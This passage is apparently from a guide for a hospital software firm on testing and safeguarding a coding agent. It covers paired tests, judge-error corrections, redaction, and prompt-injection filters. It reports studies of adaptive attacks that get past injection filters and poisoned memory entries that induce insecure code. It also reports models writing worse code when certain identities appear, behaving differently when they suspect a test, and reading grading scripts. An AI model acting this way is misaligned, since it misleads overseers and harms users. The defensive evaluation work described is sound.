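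If each task is run several times, the firm should average the results for each task and then use a randomisation test. A program randomly swaps the labels of the two arms within each task and recalculates the overall difference, repeating this thousands of times. If the shuffled differences are seldom as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation for it. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) applies this method to 40 tax cases with five repeats each, and describes this as a pilot-sized sample. The method also avoids the usual error bars based on the normal curve, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warn against in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The Python library *evalci* (2026) covers power calculations, grouped data and Holm's correction.

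### Grading the results

Some runs will produce nothing to grade. Suppose the agent finishes all 100 runs with the neutral header, and 20 of the programs have a flaw. With the military hospital's name, it refuses 40 of 100 runs, and 12 of the 60 finished programs have a flaw. The flaw rate among finished programs is 20% in both cases, so a test that scores only those programs would show no effect. But the firm gets 80 good programs with the neutral header and only 48 with the hospital's name.

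The main measure should therefore be the share of all runs that end in a complete and secure result. Refusals, empty replies, timeouts and flawed programs all count as failures. Booz Allen left refused runs out of its scores, whereas *OpenGameEval* keeps every attempt. If a run switches to the fallback model, the firm should record the switch and grade the fallback's output, since that is what its developers would receive. It should also count each kind of failure separately, because a refusal and an open login need different remedies. It can then check whether the code itself got worse by comparing the tasks that the agent completed in both arms.

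Mistakes by an LLM judge make a real difference between arms look smaller. The judge's sensitivity is the share of flawed programs it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound programs it passes. If both are 0.91, a true vulnerability rate of 19% appears as 24.6% (0.19 × 0.91 + 0.81 × 0.09), and a true rate of 27.2% appears as 31.3%. The difference shrinks from 8.2 points to 6.7, and the firm needs about 700 runs per arm instead of 414. In general, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.82 here.

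Judge errors could have made the gap in CrowdStrike's DeepSeek results look smaller or larger than it was. The reported rates of 19% and 27.2% are based on a judge's verdicts, and if the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.91, the true gap would have been about 10 points. CrowdStrike published the judge's accuracy and F1 score (another summary of its errors), but not its sensitivity or specificity. The calculation also assumes that the judge was equally accurate in both arms.

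Errors that differ between the arms are the greater danger. Suppose 19% of programs are flawed in both arms, but the word "military" makes the judge more likely to flag sound programs, lowering its specificity from 0.91 to 0.85. The measured rates would be 24.6% without the word and 29.4% with it, a gap of almost five points where none exists. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a real case in which judges graded one model's answers to biology questions much more accurately than another's. A correction that assumed equal accuracy then identified the wrong model as better, with high confidence.

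The grader therefore must not know which arm a program came from. The agent may have copied the hospital's name into a comment, which could reveal the arm even if the label is hidden. A script should replace every inserted name with the same placeholder before the grader reads the code.

People should also grade a random sample from each arm by hand, to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the standard correction:

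true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction requires more hand grading than most operators would guess. In one of their examples, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a confidence interval less than ten points wide requires about 200 hand-graded answers. CrowdStrike's employee graded 85. The correction also fails when the judge misses nearly every problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for a live transaction agent that caught about a fifth of the known problem patterns and reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch. Finding the true rate after such a result requires human grading.

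Where possible, the firm should use an ordinary program for the grading. The program can check whether the software calculates the right dose or, as Hirundo did, whether a known attack succeeds. Such checks miss flaws that nobody thought to test for, but a hospital's name won't affect their results.

### Testing the whole agent

A model can behave quite differently once it has tools, a long context and a long job. Pasting each task into a chat window and grading the reply would take much less work, but it may not show how the agent will behave when deployed.

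In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful requests to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a chatbot and as an agent. It refused 58% as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. To find the reason, they added the parts of the agent's prompt one by one and measured how clearly the model's internal activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The tool specifications, which describe the available tools and how to call them, reduced this separation the most in all three models tested. A chatbot prompt of similar length without tools reduced it much less, so length alone wasn't the cause. Rewriting the specifications from their usual structured format into plain text restored much of the separation.

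These requests were harmful, and the hospital software firm is more worried about refusals of harmless ones. But the refusal rate can fall from 58% to 3% when the model gets tools, so a rate measured without tools clearly doesn't predict what the agent will do.

Input length can also affect an agent's behavior. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to agent tasks. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to roughly 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its main text. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks.

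The kind and position of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano handled ordinary prose better than random tokens, and handled descriptions of other tasks worst. Padding did more harm after the task than before it. So if the firm tests a 30-page security scan that contains an exploit, the neutral version should be another 30-page scan in the same position. If the neutral version had no scan, the firm could mistake an effect of length for an effect of the exploit.

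Long prompts can also invalidate a test if the software shortens them without warning. The software that ran Lamberti's local models silently cut prompts to 4,096 tokens, which removed the instructions and most of the code from the longest tasks. In the original results, only one of five local models showed a significant gain in correctness from the better feedback. After Lamberti repeated the affected runs with the full prompts, four did. The firm should log the number of tokens the model received at every step and check it against the number the agent sent.

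The length of the job matters separately from the length of the context. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested models by having them make a series of edits to a document and then undo them, so that a perfect model would return the original. Four GPT models did worse with file and code tools than without them, by about six points on average after 20 steps. The researchers used a basic agent program and note that a better one might improve the results. Most models handled Python files almost perfectly, so a coding agent may have less trouble than these averages suggest.

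The most important finding for a paired test is that the harm from irrelevant files grew with the number of steps. Removing them improved GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two steps and by 6.3 points after 20, so a short test would have missed nearly all of the harm. Short tests can also make different models look alike. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were within half a point of each other after two steps but almost 16 points apart after 20.

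Most of the models in these studies are small or old, so their figures don't predict what a current agent will do. The changes also went in different directions for different models, so the firm can't correct for them by guessing. It should test the exact model version it will deploy, with the same system prompt, tools, memory, permissions and fallback settings. Some of the test tasks should last as long as a real working session.

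The agent should work in a sealed copy of its normal environment that saves its emails to a file instead of sending them. For the main comparison, web searches should return saved pages, as in Hagar's experiment, so that both arms see the same results. Saved pages make the test slightly less realistic, but they prevent a change to a website from deciding the outcome.

### Models that suspect a test

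Some recent models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and they may act more carefully in those cases. If this happens equally often in both arms, the extra care may hide a difference that would appear in real work. If the inserted context looks staged, it will happen mostly in the arm with that context, and the test will partly measure the model's reaction to signs of a test. Olejnik's complaint about Booz Allen's prompts applies here, because a user's announcement that their code is for the FBI may also look odd to a model.

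The best remedy is to give the model few signs that it is being tested. Real tickets are better than invented ones, and a repository with its normal history is better than a folder called "eval_tasks". Invented patients need believable names and records.

The grading code and the correct answers should be on a different machine from the agent, because agents can open files they don't need for the task. In a later round of Lamberti's experiment, the Claude models read or searched the task's script in 26 of 1,116 calls, although the prompt already contained it. According to the logs, they never opened the answer-checking code, but an operator shouldn't have to rely on agents not opening it.

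The firm should also save the model's reasoning wherever the provider shows it, and count how often the model mentions a test in each arm. Reasoning can reveal other problems too: Booz Allen could read it for three of its five models, and in one run MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against military work before writing the code anyway. A lack of such remarks proves little, because a model doesn't necessarily mention everything that affects its answer.

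Discarding the runs in which the model suspects a test would be a mistake, for the same reason that discarding refusals is. If the military hospital's name causes the suspicion, the remaining runs are no longer comparable with those in the neutral arm. It is better to keep every run and check whether the difference between the arms grows as the tasks become more realistic. If it does, the test probably understates the problem. A model that behaves well only when tested could still pass, so the firm will need to repeat the comparison in production.

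### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

The firm should write its pass rule before seeing any results, as *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) did with its criteria and thresholds. Otherwise, someone who wants to launch the agent will usually find a task to exclude or a cutoff to move. The rule should name the main measure, the two arms to compare, the number of tasks and repeats, and the correction for testing several contexts.

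It should also state how large a loss the firm can accept. The absence of a significant difference is not enough, because a test with 20 runs per arm will seldom find one even if the agent is dangerous. The firm needs evidence that any harm is small. If it can accept a loss of five points in the share of complete and secure results, the rule could look like this:

| 95% confidence interval for the loss | Decision |
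|---|---|
| Entirely below 5 points | Pass |
| Entirely above 5 points | Fail |
| Includes 5 points | Undecided: run one extension on new tasks, or treat as a fail if a mistake could harm a patient |

To have an 80% chance of meeting this standard, the firm needs about 970 independent runs per arm, assuming the context has no effect and 19% of runs fail in each arm. Pairing might reduce this to about 630, under the earlier assumption about variation between repeats. A firm that can't do that many runs can accept a wider margin for low-risk tasks, but it should then state that it is tolerating a larger possible loss. It should also decide in advance how many runs any extension will add, because if it keeps adding runs until the result looks good, it will probably get the result it wants.

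The rule also needs a minimum standard for the neutral arm. In Hirundo's test, 59% of the applications for the better-served customer were open to attack, and an agent that did equally badly for every customer could still pass a paired test.

Leaks need a stricter rule because a single one can do serious harm. An agent should fail the test if it includes even one real password or patient record in an outgoing message. Even after *n* runs without a leak, the true leak rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, so an agent that passes 300 runs could still leak in about 1% of runs.

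If the agent fails, someone should first read the failed runs to check that the grader was right. If the task doesn't need the context, the firm can remove it. Otherwise, the firm can try another model from its shortlist or give those tasks to a developer. It then has to test the new arrangement on fresh tasks, because a team that adjusts a prompt until the agent passes the old tasks may have fixed only those tasks. The firm also has to test again when the provider releases a new version of the model. If no candidate passes on dose calculations, the agent shouldn't do them, even if it passes on everything else.

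## Screening and rewriting inputs

Input screening uses software to detect sensitive material and remove, replace or rewrite it before the model reads it. Suppose the hospital software firm's agent writes worse code when a military hospital's name appears in a licence header. The agent doesn't need the name to fix a login form, so a program could remove it first.

Screening works fairly well for keeping personal data away from a provider but poorly against a determined attacker. No published study seems to have tested whether screening out a political or identity trigger restores the quality of the code a model writes. Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen tested this, so the case for screening as a remedy for degraded code rests on inference.

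### Finding the sensitive text

The simplest detector searches for listed words, such as client names, and for patterns, such as the shape of an email address. It is fast, and anyone can see why it flagged something. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) used 1,300 invented samples to test ways of protecting requests to cloud models. Patterns alone caught every email address and every Amazon cloud access key, but missed every personal name, postal address and password, because these have no fixed shape.

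A trained classifier uses the surrounding sentence to recognise names, places and organisations. When Agyemang and colleagues added one, it still missed 12.3% of personal names and 25.9% of organisation names. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) reports much better results on a task that turns CVs into profiles. Pattern matching caught 88.9% of the personal data, and three designs that included a classifier caught all of it. The fastest of the three took about 13 milliseconds, compared with nine seconds for a model call. The added delay is therefore no reason to avoid a classifier, but operators have to measure its accuracy on their own documents.

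*RedactionBench* (2026) reports that small classifiers beat fine-tuned small language models at detecting sensitive material, so a larger detector isn't necessarily better. Custom patterns can also help a lot. Agyemang and colleagues' detector missed 79.8% of employee numbers, but it missed none after they added one pattern for the format. The hospital software firm should write similar patterns for its patient numbers and project names.

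Some clues to a person's identity are much harder to find than explicit descriptions. For example, a program that deletes the phrase "Brazilian developer" will leave the developer's Portuguese comments in the code. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested first names, dialect and earlier conversations as signs of identity, alongside explicit descriptions.

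### Replacing names and putting them back

Plain redaction replaces every name with the same mark, such as [PERSON], so the model can't tell the doctor from the patient. Consistent placeholders avoid this by giving each name its own label and using that label throughout. The software keeps a table matching labels to names, and uses it to put the names back into the model's reply.

Here is how a support ticket might pass through such a system:

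| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| The hospital's ticket | Dr Weiss, Fort Hale Military Hospital: The dose screen shows 1,000 mg for Sean O'Neill, who weighs 16 kg. It should show 240 mg. |
| What the model reads | Dr PERSON_1, ORG_1: The dose screen shows 1,000 mg for PERSON_2, who weighs 16 kg. It should show 240 mg. |
| What the model writes | Dr PERSON_1, the screen used the adult dose for PERSON_2. It now calculates the dose from body weight. |
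| What the doctor receives | Dr Weiss, the screen used the adult dose for Sean O'Neill. It now calculates the dose from body weight. |

The replacement does no harm here because the fault depends on the patient's weight, not on anyone's name. The next day, Dr Weiss reports that the software won't save a prescription for Sean O'Neill, although it saves everyone else's. The model receives this report with PERSON_2 in place of the patient's name. The fault is caused by the apostrophe in O'Neill, which ends a piece of text too early in a database command, and the placeholder has removed it. If the agent tests the form with PERSON_2, it will work, and the agent may close the ticket. A form that an apostrophe can break may also be open to SQL injection, so closing the ticket could leave a security hole as well as a bug.

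Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, replace real values with realistic invented ones of the same type. This keeps more of the text's structure, but an invented name without an apostrophe, such as "Brown", would hide the fault in the form just as PERSON_2 does. Sadani and Kumar found that their small language model copied invented values from the examples in its instructions, whatever text it received, until they varied those examples. At the hospital software firm, this copying could give two patients the same name and mix up their records.

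Agents complicate the restoration step. If the agent looks up PERSON_2 in a database, the software has to insert the real name before the tool runs and then screen the result. Agyemang and colleagues' program protects privacy by deleting its table of names and placeholders after each request. But an agent makes many requests in one run, so the firm should keep a single table until the run ends. Otherwise, PERSON_1 could refer to the doctor at one step and the patient at another. The program also restores only exact matches, so if the model writes "Person 1" in an email to the doctor, the program won't replace it with the doctor's name.

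### What redaction costs and what it misses

Studies disagree on how much redaction reduces usefulness. Agyemang and colleagues had a small model answer the original and redacted versions of the same prompts, and a judge model choose the better answer. The judge preferred the answer to the original prompt in 78% of 50 samples with personal data and 80% of 50 with passwords and keys. A different judge, given 20 samples, preferred it in 75%. *Redakto* (2026), which describes another redaction tool, reports that anonymised texts remained about as useful as the originals in most cases.

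Both findings could be true. A judge may prefer an answer that uses the person's name even if the other answer is equally correct, so a preference of 78% doesn't mean that redaction spoiled 78% of the answers. The samples were also small, and the model that wrote the answers had only four billion parameters. *Redacting Personal Data* leaves the question of how placeholders affect answers to future work. None of the three measured whether an agent completes fewer coding tasks with placeholders, so the firm should run its own tasks with and without them to find out.

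Agyemang and colleagues' best combination of methods leaked only 0.6% of personal data, counting partial matches. But it first sent easy requests to a small model on the user's own computer, and that model handled 94% of the requests with personal data. Developers of coding agents can't rely on this routing, because only 38% of the code requests stayed on the computer. When placeholders were the only protection, 42.8% of the sensitive items in code still reached the provider word for word. Many of them were internal function names and database structures, which a detector built for personal data isn't designed to find.

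### Removing passages the task does not need

An operator can also drop whole passages. Laban and colleagues found that removing irrelevant files can improve an agent's work. However, it is difficult to decide what is irrelevant.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, automated the decision for agents that use tools. Their system adds a screener to information-flow control, and each step works as follows:

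1. The screener picks out the passages that the agent's next action depends on. One version asks a second language model, and another measures how much attention a small model pays to each passage.
2. The software combines the trust and secrecy labels of those passages and masks everything with a more restrictive label.
3. The agent proposes a tool call based on what is left.
4. If the combined label doesn't permit that call, the software asks the user.

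In 629 AgentDojo benchmark cases, RTBAS with GPT-4o as the agent stopped every attack that broke its rules. In one case, the system didn't track the hostile text because it was inside a passage labelled as the user's own.

With the language-model screener, the agent completed less than 1% fewer tasks under attack and 10% fewer with no attack. With the attention screener, it completed 3% fewer under attack and 7.4% fewer with no attack. The no-attack losses matter more to most operators, since most runs contain no attack. In the Slack messaging tasks, completion fell to 22% with the language-model screener and 33% with the attention screener, because many of those tasks involved reading an untrusted web page and acting on it. The test skipped forbidden calls without asking a user, who could have prevented some of the losses by approving some calls.

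Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking to test for accidental leaks. Masking all private data prevented leaks, but the agent completed only 35% of the tasks. With RTBAS and the language-model screener, it completed 40% if the user refused every request for approval and 83% if the user granted them all. The paper seems to swap the definitions of its two error rates. By the usual definitions, the system asked for approval needlessly in three of the 37 tasks and failed to ask when it should have in four. Failing to ask may leave a task unfinished but shouldn't leak a secret, because the model can't see the masked data. The system protected private data as well as a human expert did, though 37 tasks are too few to establish a leak rate. On banking tasks, RTBAS increased the running time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

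RTBAS might not protect the military hospital's name, because a licence header in the firm's own code would normally count as trusted. The firm would have to label the header confidential, separately from the code below it.

Removing too much context can make the code an agent writes less secure. *A.S.E 2.0* gives an example in which GPT-5.4 had to complete a program that reads GIF images. One selection of context included code for another image format, Targa, with a safety check that the GIF code also needed. The model copied the check, and its code was secure in every run. With four other selections that lacked the check, the code passed all its tests, but in every run a GIF with a width of zero could exploit it. A screener might well judge Targa code irrelevant to a task about GIFs. The firm should therefore be much more willing to cut old notes and search results than source code.

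### Rewriting into neutral terms

Rewriting keeps the request but removes the details that shouldn't affect the answer. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this idea. Its system finds words that describe the user, asks a language model whether the answer depends on them, and removes those that don't matter. For example, it might keep the user's age in a question about medicine but would remove it from one about geography.

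Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 18 identities on four benchmarks of questions and safety prompts. They measured how far the score for each identity was from the average across identities, and rewriting reduced this distance by 77% on average. Before rewriting, the distance was already below one point for ten of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. One large drop, from 4.5 points to 0.25, raises the average reduction, which is about 69% when all 12 combinations have equal weight.

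Removing the identity was almost certain to reduce the differences between answers, because it makes the 18 versions of a question nearly identical. More usefully, the resulting answers were no worse than answers to questions that had never mentioned an identity. Instructing the model to ignore the user's identity was less reliable, and on the safety benchmark it increased the differences by 32%.

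The argument for code is similar. If a model writes worse code when it reads "Tibet", removing every sign of Tibet should restore its baseline performance, because it then receives the baseline prompt. That is reasonable, but real software may miss some clues. Agyemang and colleagues tested 20 texts that identified someone only through their circumstances, such as a job and a spouse's employer. A judge model could identify the person or organisation in 19 texts before any change, 19 after placeholder replacement and all 20 after rewriting, so neither method helped.

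A placeholder is also new text that could affect the model. Removing a detail doesn't always help. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, GPT-OSS solved more problems when the prompt described the developer, so deleting the description would have lowered its score.

Rewriting is riskier for code than for general questions, because one changed term can change the task. Agyemang and colleagues' program rejects a rewrite if it keeps fewer than 70% of the key technical terms, so a bug report with ten such terms could lose three and still pass. They also saw the rewriting model invent details. The firm should limit rewriting to prose, such as the description in a ticket, and leave code and error messages unchanged.

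The firm can check the inference by adding a version with the screened licence header to its paired test. If the agent does as well with the screened header as with the neutral one, and worse with the original, the firm will have better evidence than any published so far.

### Filters for hostile instructions

A prompt-injection filter is a classifier that looks for instructions aimed at the agent. These filters often do well in published tests because the tests use a fixed list of known attacks, whereas a real attacker can change the text and try again.

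*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested four filters against an automated attacker that received the filter's score after every attempt. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. People in a public competition also got past all the filters. Many successful attacks read like ordinary workplace notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also flag many genuine notes.

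Someone emailing the hospital software firm's support address wouldn't see the filter's score, so the 90% figure is close to a worst case. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested attackers who could see only what the agent did. On a small Qwen model, the best fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack.

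Other filters remove the suspicious passage and keep the rest of the document. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports that its filter kept the attack success rate below 1% against attacks that its developers wrote by hand to get past it. In *MINE* (2026), 4.8% of adaptive attacks succeeded on short documents, where the model answered 85% of the questions correctly. On long documents, 23.2% succeeded and the model answered 65% correctly. These results are promising, but the developers designed the attacks on their own filters. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also been reported to keep attack success rates near zero.

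Security rules in the prompt do not replace a filter. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran Codex with GPT-5.4 1,920 times in repositories that contained a malicious script. Adding security rules to the prompt led the agent to raise more alerts but didn't significantly reduce successful attacks, often because the alert came after the script had run. The attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests and in 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. An agent can run a test file without reading it, so the malicious code might never pass through a filter on the model's inputs.

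*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine set-ups under more than 20,000 attacks from a program that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary software checked the model's replies for secrets, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. The firm can still use an input filter, because it is cheap and stops crude attacks, but it should set the agent's permissions as if the filter didn't exist.

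### Screening what the agent saves to memory

A bad note in an agent's memory can do harm for months. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok each remember an insecure preference, such as using an outdated security function "for ease of debugging", and then gave each assistant a related programming task in a new session.

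The stored preferences raised the average vulnerability rate by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and the programming language. The share of ChatGPT's Python programs with a flaw rose from 54.3% to 69.0%. Each preference matched a flaw that the task already made likely, so ordinary notes should do less harm. Developers would seldom notice the cause, because ChatGPT mentioned the stored preference in only 2.3% of its answers and Gemini in 10.3%.

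Adding better entries later didn't reliably solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues stored a different or partly changed preference, both ChatGPT and Gemini kept the old one. A direct contradiction replaced the old entry in ChatGPT, but Gemini stored both. Adding 14 harmless entries to ChatGPT's memory didn't weaken the effect either. An operator that finds a bad entry should delete it.

It is better to stop a risky entry before the agent saves it. Chen and colleagues had a language model check whether each proposed entry might lead to insecure code. It caught all 29 risky entries in the ChatGPT test, taking 1.5 seconds per entry, and all 28 in the Gemini test, taking 2.9 seconds. However, a filter that misses about 10% of risky entries could still catch all 29. The researchers wrote 15 harmless entries for another experiment, such as a preference for type hints, but report testing the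 filter only on risky ones, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

A standing request to write secure code reduced the vulnerability rate by 19.7 to 33.6 points, but in one set-up ChatGPT's average pass rate fell by 15.9 points.

The hospital software firm should screen notes for client names, patient details and working exploits as well as insecure habits. The screening can be strict, because the agent can usually finish its current task without saving anything. A separate memory for each client would keep one hospital's details out of another's work. Each entry should also have an expiry date, since many insecure settings start as temporary debugging measures.

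### Deciding what to do with an alarm

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when sensitive inputs are rare. Suppose 0.5% of inputs are sensitive, and the screen catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. For 100,000 inputs, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Not sensitive | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,465 | 97,535 | 100,000 |

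Only 475 of the 2,465 alarms (about 19%) are correct. Catching every sensitive input would raise that share to 20%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 70%. The firm should put most of its effort into reducing false alarms, for example by running a slower second check on flagged inputs.

Agents make the problem worse because they read so much. If an agent reads 50 harmless inputs in one run, and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A rule that stopped the agent at every alarm would stop most of its work. The response should depend on what the screen found and how much harm a mistake could do:

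| Response | When it makes sense | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the run and let it continue | A client's name or another possible trigger | Almost nothing |
| Route it to another model | Material with which the usual model failed its paired test, or data that the provider mustn't receive | Perhaps a weaker answer |
| Hold it for a person | A possible injection, if the agent can take harmful actions | A delay and a few minutes of someone's time |
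| Block the text | A real password or access key that the task doesn't need | A task that may fail |

Marking should be the default because it is practical for the firm to do for all 2,465 alarms. If a person spent two minutes on each alarm instead, that would take about 82 hours.

When the software removes or blocks something, it should add a notice to both the text the model receives and the final report. Otherwise the agent may guess at the missing part, and nobody will know why the result is wrong. The notice should be short and neutral, such as "text removed here", because a security warning might change the code the model writes.

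## Checking the agent's output

An input screen can remove only what somebody thought to look for. If an unsuspected word makes an agent write worse code, the screen will let the word through and the paired test won't include it. A check on the finished work can still find the defect, such as a login form that lets anyone in, whether the cause was a military hospital's name, a badly phrased ticket or chance.

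Output checks also catch the many flaws that no trigger caused. In CrowdStrike's DeepSeek example, a check that stopped 80% of the flawed programs would cut the vulnerability rate from 19% to 3.8% without the trigger and from 27.2% to 5.4% with it. Removing the trigger would only lower the 27.2% rate to 19%.

Testing whether a program works is not enough, because a working program can still be insecure. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study, funded by the security company Checkmarx, of four models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Between 83% and 95% of the answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the security flaw that the task was designed to provoke. Results should be better on everyday tasks, since not all of them invite a flaw.

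The main options, from cheapest to most expensive, are a security instruction in the prompt, static analysis, tests that attack the program, review by a second model, and review by a person.

### Asking for secure code

A security instruction takes effect before the agent writes anything, so it isn't strictly a check, but it needs no list of triggers either. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) is the largest test of such instructions on complete applications. It used 100 web application specifications, from single-purpose tools to platforms with several user roles. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each built every application twice, once from the plain specification and once with an extra paragraph of security requirements, such as salted password hashing and protection against SQL injection.

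Andročec ran the same set of scanners on all 400 applications. Four analyzed the source code (Bandit, Semgrep, progpilot and a security plugin for ESLint), two checked outside libraries against databases of known vulnerabilities (npm audit and pip-audit), and three probed the running application (ZAP, Nikto and sqlmap). Applications averaged 20.1 findings without the security paragraph and 13.5 with it. The reduction was 35% after adjustment for the agent, programming language and task complexity, and it was similar for both agents. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

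However, the paragraph also raised the average number of outside libraries from about three to more than six, and serious library warnings rose from 198 to 344. The agents often treated the requirements as features to build, and added login packages to applications that had no users. In the JavaScript applications, three packages accounted for all the warnings from newly added libraries. Twelve applications used only alternatives to those packages and had no serious library warnings. That is a small sample, and the agents chose the packages themselves, but an operator can easily name approved libraries in the instruction.

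The findings are scanner reports, not confirmed vulnerabilities, and most of the reduction was in simple issues such as missing security headers and cookie settings. Carrying out the instruction raised Claude Code's median time per application from 180 to 350 seconds.

Earlier results on whether security prompts make generated code safer are mixed. Among the studies that Andročec reviews, Tony and colleagues found that security-focused prompts substantially reduced weaknesses in Python code. Kharma and colleagues tested five models in four languages and found that prompting changed the kinds of flaws but didn't significantly reduce their number. On BaxBench, a general reminder about security helped reasoning models but not others. In SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for real open-source projects, only 11.8% of the best agent's solutions were secure, and hints about the vulnerability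 didn't help.

Andročec suggests that an instruction helps most when an agent chooses the defaults for a new application, and much less when it edits an existing one. This fits the results reasonably well, although the studies also differ in their models and measures. The hospital software firm's agent mostly edits existing code, so the firm should expect less than a one-third reduction.

The wording of the prompt may matter too. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues gave five newer models 1,126 coding requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. They gave each model every request in four forms: with no security guidance, with an instruction to act as a security researcher, with a warning that the code had a security issue, and with a scanner's list of specific issues. The scanner's list gave the lowest average severity for most models, while the researcher role didn't reliably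 help.

These results are weak evidence for either conclusion. The overall difference between the scanner's list and the request without guidance was not statistically significant, and the prompts had only a small effect on which kinds of flaws appeared (Cramér's V was 0.117, on a scale from 0 to 1). The same scanner, OpenGrep, both supplied the list and graded the new code. The score was an average per flaw, so a program with one serious flaw would score worse than a program with the same flaw and ten trivial ones.

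Stating specific conditions in the prompt is probably more useful than assigning the agent a role. *The Language of Security* found that three open models wrote vulnerable code more often when the researchers deleted phrases that stated guards or qualifications. The firm should therefore write "show the record only if the user works at the patient's hospital" rather than "act as a security expert". Even a good instruction may not make the code equally secure for every customer. In Luria's test, the US contractor's applications were still easier to hack when the prompt included one.

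### Static analysis

Static analysis examines code without running it. It often takes only seconds and is good at finding fixed patterns, such as a password written into the code or a database command assembled from user input. It is worse at detecting that something is missing. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* covers a study by DryRun, which sells a competing kind of analysis tool. According to the study, simple pattern-based tools flag dangerous function calls but don't check whether the code that enforces logins is connected to the pages it should protect. Such a tool could therefore pass an application like the one R1 wrote for a Uyghur community, in which anyone could open the administration page.

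*Hidden in the Comments* tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each model completed 700 small web functions in which a code comment gave an insecure direction, and 700 ordinary Python tasks with no such comment. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completions for the web functions had a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% for the ordinary tasks.

The comparison overstates the effect of a planted comment because every web function passed user input to a risky operation, which the ordinary tasks seldom did. The comment was also the task itself. One told the model to run whatever operating-system command the web request named, which is hard to do safely. The experiment shows that small models follow insecure directions, but not how often a stray comment would lead to insecure code in an otherwise sensible task. The researchers didn't measure larger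 models, though they give one example in which DeepSeek V4-Pro refused an insecure request made directly but carried it out when it appeared as a comment.

They then tested whether three screens would catch the flawed programs:

| Screen | Flawed programs missed |
|---|---|
| Bandit, a pattern scanner for Python | 78.6% |
| Taint analysis, which traces user input through the program | 67.9% |
| Phi-3, a small language model used as a judge | 29.0% |
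| All three together | 21.6% |

The researchers had no independent list of flaws, so they counted a program as flawed if any of five detectors flagged it. These three screens were among the five. Leaving out the screen under test raised the miss rates by up to four percentage points. The true rates could be higher still, because flaws that no detector found aren't counted. They could also be lower, because some apparent misses may be another detector's false alarms. Either way, a clean scan is weak evidence that a program is safe.

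### Booz Allen's claim about scanners

Booz Allen makes the stronger claim that the Chinese models in its test often wrote code with exploitable flaws that standard scanners missed. Its main report calls the flaws "highly obfuscated" and states that traditional tools can't catch them. If this is right, static analysis gives little protection against the problem an operator is worried about.

Booz Allen offers almost no evidence that scanners miss flaws. It doesn't name a scanner that missed one, count the misses or show an example. The only scanner result in its appendix suggests the opposite. Semgrep, a common scanner, reported a high number of findings in code MiniMax wrote for a military task, and Booz Allen cites that number as a sign that the code was worse than usual. The same code had six "phantom imports", references to libraries that don't exist, which a developer would normally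 discover when trying to install them.

A weaker version of the claim is almost certainly true, because scanners miss many flaws in anyone's code. To show that these flaws were unusually well hidden, Booz Allen would have to run the same scanners on programs with confirmed flaws and compare how often they miss flaws in a US agency's programs and in a neutral customer's. It presumably still has the code, so this should be possible.

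### Tests that attack the program

An exploit test runs the finished program and attacks it, as Hirundo did with the applications from Qwen3-Coder. This takes more work than a scan because someone has to write the attacks and the program has to run, but a successful attack leaves little doubt that the flaw is real. An exploit test can also reveal a missing login check, because it tries to open the page without logging in.

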